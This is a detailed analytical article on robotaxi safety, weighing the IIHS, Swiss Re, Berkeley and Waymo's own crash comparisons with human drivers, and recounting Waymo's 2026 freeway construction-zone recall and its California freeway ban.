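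|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 76% (66% to 84%) | 82% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 71% (37% to 89%) | 78% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 35% (4% to 58%) | 76% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 4% higher (87% lower to 3.7 times as high) | No Waymo injury crashes |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it is too uncertain to interpret. San Francisco has enough crashes that its low figure needs an explanation.

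Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might be the reason, and the IIHS data support this. In San Francisco, 53% of human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, most likely because California's state database lacks many of the city's minor crashes. These missing crashes make San Francisco's human drivers look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, the San Francisco reduction is 76%, close to the reductions in the other cities.

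If San Francisco had the same ratio of non-injury crashes to injury crashes as Austin, where the same $1,000 threshold for reporting damage applies, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 50% instead of 35%.

The official traffic estimates may also be unreliable. Between 2023 and 2024, the estimated human mileage for the San Francisco area rose by 29%, while the number of crashed vehicles fell by 4%. In Phoenix, the mileage fell by 18%, with hardly any change in crashes. Teoh and colleagues suspected an error or a change in how the states report traffic. If San Francisco's traffic had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction there in 2024 would have been 46% instead of 31%. The same correction would make the Phoenix result slightly worse for Waymo. The researchers tested how this affected their overall results, and their conclusions did not change.

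The overall 68% reduction barely changes if the cities are combined differently. The researchers pooled all human miles, so Phoenix and Los Angeles supply 84% of the human data, although only two-thirds of Waymo's miles were driven there. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles in that city gives a reduction of 67%.

### Do the human injury rates agree?

The IIHS study also provides an outside check on Waymo's human benchmark. Its human injury rates include only crashes in police records, so comparing them with the benchmark requires dividing them by 0.68, the same correction Waymo uses for unreported crashes.

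| Area | IIHS human injury rate per million miles | Divided by 0.68 | Waymo benchmark | Waymo benchmark relative to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.36 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 0.98 times |
| Los Angeles | 1.75 | 2.57 | 2.49 | 0.97 times |
| Austin | 1.44 | 2.11 | 3.25 | 1.5 times |
| San Francisco | 1.28 | 1.88 | 6.71 | 3.6 times |

The two groups' benchmark rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles differ by only about 3%, even though the groups drew their areas differently and used different traffic tables and years. This is good evidence that Waymo has not inflated its benchmark in those cities.

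The gap is very large in San Francisco, and it matters because the Bay Area accounts for 59% of the injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. Part of the reason for the gap is that the data cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the federal definition of the San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other cities around the bay. During the study period, Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco itself, where streets are denser. The researchers acknowledged the mismatch but considered the wider region a reasonable comparison. Limiting the traffic data to one county would have required more time and assumptions.

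Waymo starts from a smaller area and then applies its location adjustment. The pattern across cities suggests that this adjustment explains much of the gap. The adjustment probably changes little in Phoenix and Los Angeles, where Waymo's benchmark is close to the county-wide rate, and Waymo's figures agree with the IIHS figures only in those two cities.

The IIHS rate for San Francisco may also be too low. California's crash records often lack coordinates, so the researchers had to match crashes to the area by city and region names. When the records did not give a road type, they classified roads by name and treated many that began with "SR-", for state route, as freeways. If some of those were ordinary streets, the researchers removed the crashes on them but kept the miles driven there. Scanlon and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by looking up missing coordinates and comparing crash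 locations with a map of freeways.

A benchmark based on San Francisco's own streets is in principle the better choice for a taxi fleet that worked mostly inside the city. But a rate 3.6 times as high needs more explanation than Waymo gives on its main page. An outside researcher could use the map data that Waymo publishes to calculate the human crash rate for the Bay Area with and without the location weights. If the unweighted rate were near 1.9, the weights would explain the whole gap, but a much higher rate would mean that the two groups count crashes or miles differently.

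At the IIHS human rates for all four areas, corrected for unreported crashes, human drivers would have had about 556 injury crashes over the miles Waymo drove there through June 2026. Waymo's cars had about 176, which is 68% fewer. Without the correction, the reduction would still be 53%, though that comparison is unfair to Waymo because it counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only police-reported injuries in human drivers' crashes.

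The IIHS reduction of 81% is close to Waymo's 82% partly by coincidence. The IIHS rates for Waymo and human drivers are both about 40% of the corresponding rates on Waymo's page. Teoh and colleagues counted fewer Waymo injuries because they excluded the mildest, and they used a lower human rate because they did not correct for unreported crashes and included quieter areas. These choices roughly cancel out. The agreement shows that the large reduction does not depend on one method, but the true figure could still differ from both by several percentage points.

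Atlanta's benchmark, 6.44 injury crashes per million miles, is nearly as high as San Francisco's, but no comparable IIHS rate exists for Atlanta. If the gap between the benchmark and an IIHS-style human rate were as large as in San Francisco, the IIHS-style rate would be about 1.8, and Waymo's seven injury crashes would be 55% fewer than expected, with an interval of 8% to 82%. This assumption is pessimistic, since the county-wide rates suggest a much smaller gap, but it shows how useful an outside calculation for Atlanta would be.

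### A comparison that needs no mileage

Jang's study compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so its method works even for companies that do not publish their mileage. The method can't show whether robotaxis crash less often overall.

Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate incidents, of which 828 happened between 2021 and 2024, the years covered by the national sample of police-reported crashes used for human drivers. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to assign each incident a crash type from the federal coding system based on its written account. Jang then compared the mix of crash types in the filings with the mix in the national sample under several definitions of a reportable crash, and accepted a difference only if it appeared under all of them.

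As described earlier, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path were both less common among driverless cars. The evidence is stronger for single-vehicle crashes. The model's overall accuracy on crash type was only 74%, but it correctly identified all 59 single-vehicle crashes that could be checked against the coded entries. Its mistakes were to label other crashes as single-vehicle, and correcting for them makes the driverless share even smaller.

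For turning crashes, the coded entries do not record which way the vehicles were heading, so Jang could not measure the model's accuracy directly. Jang instead counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. By that count, the driverless share was still below the human share in the simpler comparisons, but above it once Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble robotaxi driving conditions. The finding about turning crashes therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy.

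Jang's rear-end analysis uses a method called quasi-induced exposure. It treats rear-ended cars as a rough sample of the cars on the road, since drivers have little control over being rear-ended. The number of times a fleet is rear-ended can then stand in for its mileage. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times, a ratio of 0.15, close to Jang's 0.12. Both studies use the same federal reports, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the researchers sorted the crashes well than that the reports are accurate.

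Jang also compared how often the cars were already stopped at impact. When two vehicles going straight collided on crossing roads, the automated car had stopped in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. This is consistent with the automated cars often braking before another driver hits them. But a taxi that spent more time standing in traffic would also produce some of this pattern, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

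### The early comparison with Uber drivers

Before Waymo had driven far enough for these studies, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared robotaxis with Uber drivers in San Francisco. Chen and Shladover worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles sponsored the research. Uber had to report its crashes and trip mileage to a California regulator, so the researchers could compare cars doing the same work in the same city.

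Waymo's driverless cars had 14 crashes in just under a million miles, or 14.1 per million. Uber's drivers had 15.5 per million in 2020. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had 58.6 per million during unpaid trial service and 63.9 after it began charging fares. Chen and Shladover concluded that the samples were too small to show whether driverless cars were safer than people.

That caution was right because, allowing for chance, Waymo's long-run rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles, a range that includes the Uber rate. The comparison was also biased in both directions. Uber drivers may not have told the company about every crash, which would make them look safer. The robotaxis drove more at night, when there were fewer people and cars to hit, which would favor Waymo.

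The result depended mostly on which human data Waymo's crashes were compared with. Two studies that used instruments to record ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco had found rates of 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles. Waymo's 14 crashes gave a rate 9% below the Uber rate, 61% below the first instrumented rate and 72% below the second. Scanlon and colleagues' objection to Cummings's use of California ride-hailing reports also applies to the Uber data. The comparison is now useful mainly for showing how little anyone could conclude from a million miles.

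Chen and Shladover's Cruise result has held up better as a warning against judging other robotaxi companies by Waymo's record. Cruise's rate was more than four times Waymo's in the same city at about the same time, which is strong evidence that robotaxi companies can differ greatly.

### The case for mandatory mileage reports

David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the results showed that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also warned in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

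The work of sorting incidents by hand is already a problem. Three researchers sorted 977 incidents to cover three and a half years of reports, and they published their results 19 months after the last crash they studied. Jang's files contain nearly twice as many incidents from January 2025 through August 2026 as from 2021 through 2024. A language model can read them quickly, but Jang found that irrelevant details, such as the company's name, changed the model's answer in about 18% of test cases. The accounts also often omit important facts. In 18% of the airbag crashes Jang checked, the account didn't mention that an airbag had deployed.

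The more basic problem is that companies do not have to report their mileage to NHTSA. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a crash rate. Chen and Shladover could calculate one for San Francisco because California required Cruise to report its miles.

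Researchers have complained about this for years. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, a 2023 paper on driver-assistance systems, described the same dependence on figures that manufacturers choose to release. Even the figures Waymo announces can be awkward to use. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance prices, had to estimate the mileage for its period of interest by interpolating between Waymo's announced totals.

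A company can also stop publishing data it isn't required to publish. Waymo stopped disclosing its San Francisco trip numbers in 2025, according to the *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from the city's transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo still publishes its mileage, but could stop if the results get worse.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require standardized mileage reports every month, broken down by location and by whether a person was supervising the car. They also propose several changes to the crash reports:

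- one clearly marked main record for each crash, so that researchers need not remove duplicates
- standard codes for the type of crash and the damage
- injury grades on the KABCO scale that police use
- a ban on withholding the entire written account
- a clear record of whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact

Waymo's serious-injury count is in doubt because it now depends on the severity the company enters on the federal form. The federal injury grades would help settle that doubt, but only if they came from police reports. If a company estimated the grades on the KABCO injury scale itself, the count would still depend on its own judgment.

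GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, welcomed the findings in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026) and called for officials to have the information they need to monitor the cars. NHTSA had declined to require mileage reports two months before the IIHS study appeared.

The case for the requirement is strong because the companies already record every mile and the extra cost should be small. But a monthly total for each city would not be enough for a fair comparison. Lin and colleagues point out that the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars operate. NHTSA should also ask for mileage by road type and time of day, so that outside researchers can adjust for night driving and separate Waymo's growing freeway mileage from its driving on city streets.

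## Is the average human driver a fair comparison?

Even with better mileage reports, researchers would still have to decide which human drivers make a fair comparison. Waymo and IIHS both used the average driver in the same areas, which includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, some of them in very old cars. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman calls it unfair to compare these drivers with a brand-new robotaxi full of safety equipment. Koopman, who works on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best-known critics of the industry's safety claims.

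### Drunk, tired and distracted drivers

Koopman (2023) testified to a US House committee that human drivers average about one death per 100 million miles, a figure that includes drunk, distracted and unbelted drivers. According to slides by Koopman (2023), alcohol played a part in 28% of fatal crashes in 2019, speeding in 26%, distraction in 9% and drowsiness in 2%. Koopman suggested using an unimpaired, undistracted driver in a new car as the standard.

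Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo, as researchers do for any new safety technology. Drunk drivers are part of the status quo, and a city benefits when a robotaxi replaces one. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, but add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

Waymo's reply is strongest if its cars replace a representative mix of drivers, and nobody knows whether they do. A passenger going home from a bar might otherwise have driven drunk or called an Uber with a sober driver.

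Koopman's percentages allow a rough test of how much bad driving could affect the comparison. They add up to 65%, which is too high because crashes involving more than one factor are counted more than once. Removing 65% of the expected human crashes, but none of the miles, would leave about 358 injury crashes and 20 serious-injury crashes. Waymo had 182 injury crashes, which would still be 49% fewer, and three serious-injury crashes, which would be 85% fewer.

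This test understates Waymo's advantage in one respect, because a sober driver can still be hit by a drunk one. But it may also overstate the advantage, because police often cannot tell that a driver was distracted. The percentages also describe fatal crashes, and minor crashes probably have a different mix of causes. Still, bad driving by a minority is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

David Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argued that nobody yet knew. He quoted an expert, Henry Liu, who found Waymo's numbers promising but had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied the same year that the cars endanger people 80% to 90% less often than humans do on a wide range of measures. The Argument made the stronger case about human drivers in general, and the IIHS study has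 since addressed much of Liu's concern. But comparing the cars with human drivers in general is a poor way to judge how they compare with careful drivers.

### A simulated attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a careful driver only in simulation. Its model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, alert and already looking at the hazard when it appears.

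Nobody can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while paying attention. The same person may be attentive at one intersection and distracted at the next. A rate for sober drivers would be almost as hard to calculate. Police record some of the drunk drivers who crash, but there are no good local figures for how many miles people drive drunk, so researchers cannot subtract those miles from the total.

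The simulation avoids this problem by giving the model and Waymo's software the same emergencies. Researchers fitted the model's reaction times to the behavior of real drivers trying to avoid collisions. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo varies the details of each scenario and compares the software with the model on collisions of any severity and on collisions above a certain risk of serious injury.

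In 2022 Waymo applied the model to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. According to The Robot Report, the attentive driver prevented 62% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software prevented 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

In the simulation, Waymo's software failed to prevent 25% of the crashes and the modeled attentive driver failed to prevent 38%, so the software had about a third fewer crashes. That is a much smaller advantage than the 82% in Waymo's comparison with average drivers. The two figures measure different things, though, because the simulation tested only how each responded after someone else had created the danger. Even a careful human would do worse than the modeled driver, because no real person watches every hazard all the time. But Waymo built the model and tested its own software, and the result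 is four years old.

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a successor to NIEON that it developed with Delft University of Technology and described in *Nature Communications*. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also simulates how a driver revises their expectations as a situation develops and whether they then brake, swerve or do both.

ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprises small. According to a 2025 preprint of the research, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the model also includes known features of human perception, such as looming (the way an approaching object seems to grow) and the gradual build-up of evidence before a person decides to act. The researchers tested the model in three very different scenarios.

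ReD could bring Waymo's tests closer to the standard that critics want. Koopman's standard for defensive driving is a competent human commercial driver, and Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Koopman's ideal as a "careful and competent" person who adjusts to the context. Such a driver slows down before anything goes wrong, and quick reactions alone cannot replace that habit. Koopman imagines a city full of robotaxis that drive like average 18-year-olds. They might have very fast reactions and no identifiable defect, yet still make the roads more dangerous.

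Waymo says ReD can model this kind of anticipation. For cases such as the April 2026 crash in Atlanta, in which a taxi passed a stopped bus and was hit by a turning pickup, a simulation could estimate whether a competent driver would have slowed enough to avoid the pickup. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics could try this themselves if they had the sensor data. The announcement includes no results for Waymo's own cars.

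### Older cars and slower roads

The cars people drive are, on average, much older than Waymo's, and many lack automatic emergency braking. Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, reported in September 2026 that some critics think Waymo's comparison mainly shows how well this braking works.

Automatic braking cannot be the main explanation. By Waymo's account, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. Fitting it to every human-driven car would therefore prevent roughly one crash in eight. If the human benchmark fell by that much, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided were at intersections, where current automatic braking is much less effective.

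A study with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, tested the effect of newer cars more directly. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues compared insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles with claims against human drivers overall and against those driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

| Type of claim | Waymo compared with all drivers | Waymo compared with drivers of newer cars |
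|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

All four differences were statistically significant. They imply that drivers of newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, although rounding makes both numbers imprecise. If the human benchmark for injury crashes were 20% lower, Waymo's reduction in those crashes would be 78%.

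The study cannot separate the effect of the car from that of the driver, because people who buy new cars may drive differently. This hardly matters for a comparison with Waymo, since both the cars and the drivers make the newer-car group a tougher benchmark.

The researchers counted third-party liability claims, which other people make against a driver's insurer. A driver who rear-ends a stopped Waymo taxi would not normally have a good claim against the company, so claim figures partly reflect who was responsible, unlike Waymo's crash rates. That may be why the reduction is larger for injury claims than for injury crashes. Waymo (2024) called the study robust evidence that the company had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. Claims are a reasonable but imperfect indication of responsibility, because insurers settle some doubtful claims and some people with good cases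 never file.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports or on the correction for unreported crashes. But the study was not independent, because four of its six authors, Gode, Scanlon, Chen and Victor, also wrote Waymo's own crash comparisons. It covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage, and Waymo announced it in December 2024, before the Atlanta service opened.

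The study has apparently not appeared in a journal either. Waymo still lists it as under peer review, almost two years after announcing it. An earlier study with Swiss Re, whose results Waymo (2023) first announced, did pass peer review and appeared in the journal *Heliyon* in 2024. Over 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, Waymo had no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

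Koopman also objects that robotaxis drive at low speeds on good roads, and the IIHS data give this some support. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 48% were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. No Waymo crashes were on roads with a limit above 45 mph, where at least 20% of the human crashes happened. Part of the difference is because San Francisco accounted for 39% of the Waymo crashes but a much smaller share of the human ones.

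Waymo partly accounts for where its cars drive by comparing them with human drivers in the same half-mile cells. But a cell can contain both a quiet residential street and a fast main road, and the adjustment does not match speed limits. If the taxis favor the quiet streets, their crashes would tend to be less severe for reasons that have little to do with the software.

### Cars with nobody inside

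Of the same 64 crashes, 31 involved a Waymo with no one on board. Teoh and colleagues found that 25 of those 31 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied Waymos. They cite empty cars as one reason robotaxis have lower injury rates than human drivers.

Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board (45%) and in 6 of the 31 with an empty car (19%). If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, about 14 of them would have caused injuries instead of 6, raising the total from 21 to about 29. Increasing Waymo's current injury count in the same proportion would lower its reduction from 82% to about 75%. This is a rough estimate. The numbers are small, and empty cars may drive in different places and at different times, so their true effect on the comparison could be much larger or smaller.

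Waymo points out that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes, and airbag crashes do not depend on whether anyone is in the car. This is strong evidence that empty cars do not account for most of the advantage, but they could still account for some of it. Airbag crashes and injury crashes are different events, so the two reductions could match by coincidence. For example, a fleet with 82% fewer airbag crashes might have only 75% fewer injury crashes if every car had someone in it.

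Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists provide another check, because the injured person is usually outside the taxi. Waymo had 24 such injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 201, a reduction of 88%. Driving without passengers could explain very little of that reduction.

The effect may grow as Waymo's cars drive more of their miles empty. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. If crashes were divided between empty and occupied cars in the same proportion as miles, the IIHS injury shares imply that this change would lower Waymo's injury crash rate by about 5% without any improvement in the driving. Waymo's current figures run through June, so the next update will be the first to include that quarter.

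Whether counting empty cars is a flaw depends on the question being asked. Teoh and colleagues call it a statistical bias, but they accept that exposing fewer people to injury may be a real benefit to the public. A passenger would want the injury rate for occupied cars, which Waymo does not publish. The California figures now provide some of the data needed to calculate that rate for the state, but it is unclear which human rate to compare it with, because human-driven cars are never empty.

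### Taxi and ride-hailing drivers

Waymo says its service is comparable to human ride-hailing, which suggests that its cars most directly replace ride-hailing drivers. These drivers are presumably sober more often than the average driver and know the streets better, but they may work long shifts and spend much of the day looking at an app. They could therefore be a harder or an easier benchmark than the average driver.

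In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage by time of day, we can't tell whether Waymo's cars are riskier at night or just drive more then. Human taxi drivers probably keep similar hours, so comparing Waymo with them would reduce the distortion from differences in driving hours.

Waymo says no public data allow this comparison for the range of crashes it studies, and that seems right. The San Francisco figures from Uber's crash reports and from ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment range from 15.5 to 64.9 crashes of any severity per million miles. That range is too wide to be of much use, and the figures do not provide a reliable rate for injury crashes.

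Uber could probably fill this gap in Atlanta. Its app sends both human drivers and Waymo taxis to passengers in the same parts of the city, so Uber should know how far its human drivers travel there and which crashes they report. If it published those drivers' injury crash counts and total miles, including the miles between passengers, researchers could compare the two services street by street. Some drivers may not report every crash to Uber, but crashes that injure someone are harder to hide than those that only dent a car.

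### Could extra traffic cancel the benefit?

The crash rate per mile can fall while the number of crashes rises, if people travel more. Koopman argues that cheaper robotaxi rides will probably increase demand, and that total deaths could rise even if the cars are moderately safer than human drivers, so Koopman prefers to measure deaths per capita rather than per mile. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue more broadly that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a test.

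Waymo replies that it prevents more than 80% of crashes, so total driving would have to increase by over 80% before crashes increased overall. It considers such an increase in driving unrealistic.

The arithmetic is wrong. The benefit disappears once Waymo drives about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaces, but the growth in total traffic at that point depends on how many human miles it has replaced. In a hypothetical city where people drive 1 billion miles a year, total traffic would have grown by about 46% if Waymo had replaced 100 million of those miles, and by about 92% if it had replaced 200 million.

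| Human miles replaced (millions) | Waymo miles at which the benefit disappears (millions) | Increase in total traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 560 | 46% |
| 174 | 974 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 5,600 | 460% |

Waymo's 80% figure is correct only if its cars replace about 17% of human driving. If they replaced only 1%, an increase in total traffic of less than 5% would cancel the benefit. At 100%, the figure would greatly understate the benefit, although crash rates would almost certainly change in a city with no human drivers.

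Whether Waymo reduces injury crashes depends on how many of its passengers would otherwise have gone by car. Because 47.9% of its miles are empty, Waymo's cars carry passengers for about 52 million of every 100 million miles. Over the full 100 million miles, they would have about 67 injury crashes, as many as human drivers have in 18 million miles. The service therefore reduces injury crashes if more than 18 million of the 52 million passenger miles, or 34%, replace trips that people would have driven themselves.

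The same calculation gives very different results in different areas. It uses California's share of empty miles for every area because the other states have no published equivalent.

| Area | Smallest share of passenger miles that must replace driving |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 19% |
| Atlanta | 24% |
| Austin | 31% |
| Phoenix | 55% |
| Los Angeles | 66% |
| All areas | 34% |

In Atlanta and the Bay Area, the benefit would probably remain even if most passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a train or stayed at home. The margin is much smaller in Los Angeles, where the service would increase the number of injury crashes if half of Waymo's passenger miles replaced private driving and the other half were new car travel.

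The comparison is more favorable to Waymo if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, because taxis also travel empty between fares. Streetsblog USA cited a report that Waymos spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars. Even if each Waymo ride needed 15% more miles in total, the reduction compared with average drivers would be 80% instead of 82%. The result therefore depends on what passengers would have done without Waymo, and the company cites no survey of them.

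Waymo instead cites studies which suggest that shared driverless cars could greatly reduce total mileage. Its recent record in California does not yet show this, since its mileage there rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have expanded its fleet faster than demand grew, been moving cars into new areas, or not fully recovered from a pause in freeway driving. The occupied share had previously climbed from 45% to about 58% as the service matured, so the third-quarter setback may be temporary.

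These calculations count only crashes that involve a Waymo, but extra cars on a busy street could also lead human drivers to hit each other more often. They also assume that a passenger who would have taken the train would have faced no risk. That risk is small, since Streetsblog USA cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders. A robotaxi ride that replaces a train trip may therefore add danger even if it is much safer than driving.

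## Which dangers do the crash rates leave out?

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths. Its serious-injury category includes fatal crashes, but the company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. Judging by its record through June 2026, the result would fall just short of significance.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

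Federal reports through May 2026 show two fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos, both in 2025. A third fatal crash in June 2026 is unlikely, because Waymo's count of serious-injury crashes has not risen since the end of 2025.

In January 2025, an empty Waymo was stopped in traffic in San Francisco when an SUV approached from behind at an "extreme rate of speed", according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The SUV hit the car behind the Waymo and pushed that car into the Waymo, which spun and struck another car. One person in the vehicles died.

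The second person killed was a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, at 1:21 one morning in September 2025. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* describes an empty Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph, with its turn signal on, to let a pedestrian cross the entrance to a parking lot. A motorcycle ran into its left rear corner. The rider fell into the road, where a passing car hit them and drove away.

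According to Waymo, in both crashes someone else hit the taxi from behind or pushed another car into it. Both still count because the comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

Two crashes instead of six would be a reduction of two-thirds, but the 95% interval runs from a 96% reduction to a 21% increase. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have two or fewer crashes about 6% of the time. With no further deaths, the difference would become statistically significant at about 328 million miles, which Waymo probably reached around October 2026.

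A crash in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 could delay that. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, an oncoming car hit one stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, and the oncoming car's driver was in critical condition. A death from this crash would double Waymo's total to four, because the comparison counts each vehicle separately. Waymo would then need about 465 million miles.

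The human rate is only approximate. It includes motorcyclists, who die far more often per mile than people in cars, and driving on fast suburban roads, which Waymo's taxis seldom use. If the rate for comparable driving were half as high, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes, and Waymo's two would not be notably fewer.

Fatal crashes also make up a surprisingly large share of Waymo's serious-injury crashes. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes through June, one in Phoenix and two in the Bay Area, so they presumably include both fatal crashes. Among human drivers, the IIHS fatal crash rate is only about a tenth of Waymo's serious-injury benchmark. If one in ten serious-injury crashes were fatal, at least two out of three would be fatal about 3% of the time. This may be chance, or the two human rates may not be comparable. But Waymo's count could also be missing some non-fatal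 injuries, since a death is much harder to overlook than an injury that Waymo grades as "moderate".

In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that rate would average three deaths in 275 million miles and have a 5% chance of none, so driving that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's rate was lower. A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would need billions of miles to show it. RAND calculated that 100 test cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

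Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months. But the fleet has been in two fatal crashes, and with two deaths RAND's method would require about 578 million miles. RAND's test also fits Waymo poorly because it used deaths on all American roads, including freeways, and did not count each vehicle in a fatal crash.

For now, Waymo's case that its cars will reduce deaths rests partly on design and simulation. Waymo points out that its cars do not speed or drive drunk or distracted. In its simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That 82% is slightly higher than the 75% in Waymo's 2022 comparison with a simulated attentive driver. These are reasons to expect fewer deaths, but the crash record cannot yet confirm that there are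 fewer.

### Freeways and construction zones

The published comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and has not published a crash rate for them. Within a year it had freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), but not in Atlanta.

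The cars soon had trouble with closed lanes, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form a manufacturer files with NHTSA when it recalls a product. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way.

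Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Freeway routes disappeared from its app that Thursday (Hawkins, 2026), and the company confirmed that it had suspended them in all its US markets.

Waymo traced the problem to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, or put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of one. It decided on a recall on 8 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 affected vehicles. The new software recognizes the zones better and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected cars had the update by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the wider return was under way by 29 July. According to Gizmodo, Waymo said the return would include areas with construction.

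The fix failed within months. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone in the Bay Area. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

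Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day. The company did not say how long the suspension would last (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its cars still drive on freeways outside California with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo told Kelety that the recent construction-zone encounters involved no collisions or injuries. A freeway crash rate would therefore not include them, even though the cars drove into areas where people were working on foot. In May, seven cars made the same mistake on the same day, which also confirms that errors in a fleet are not independent.

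Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that the data still show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but that they often can't understand context. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman welcomed the California ban as firmer than earlier responses. Both can be right, because Riggs was comparing driving in general and the ban concerns one situation that the cars handled badly.

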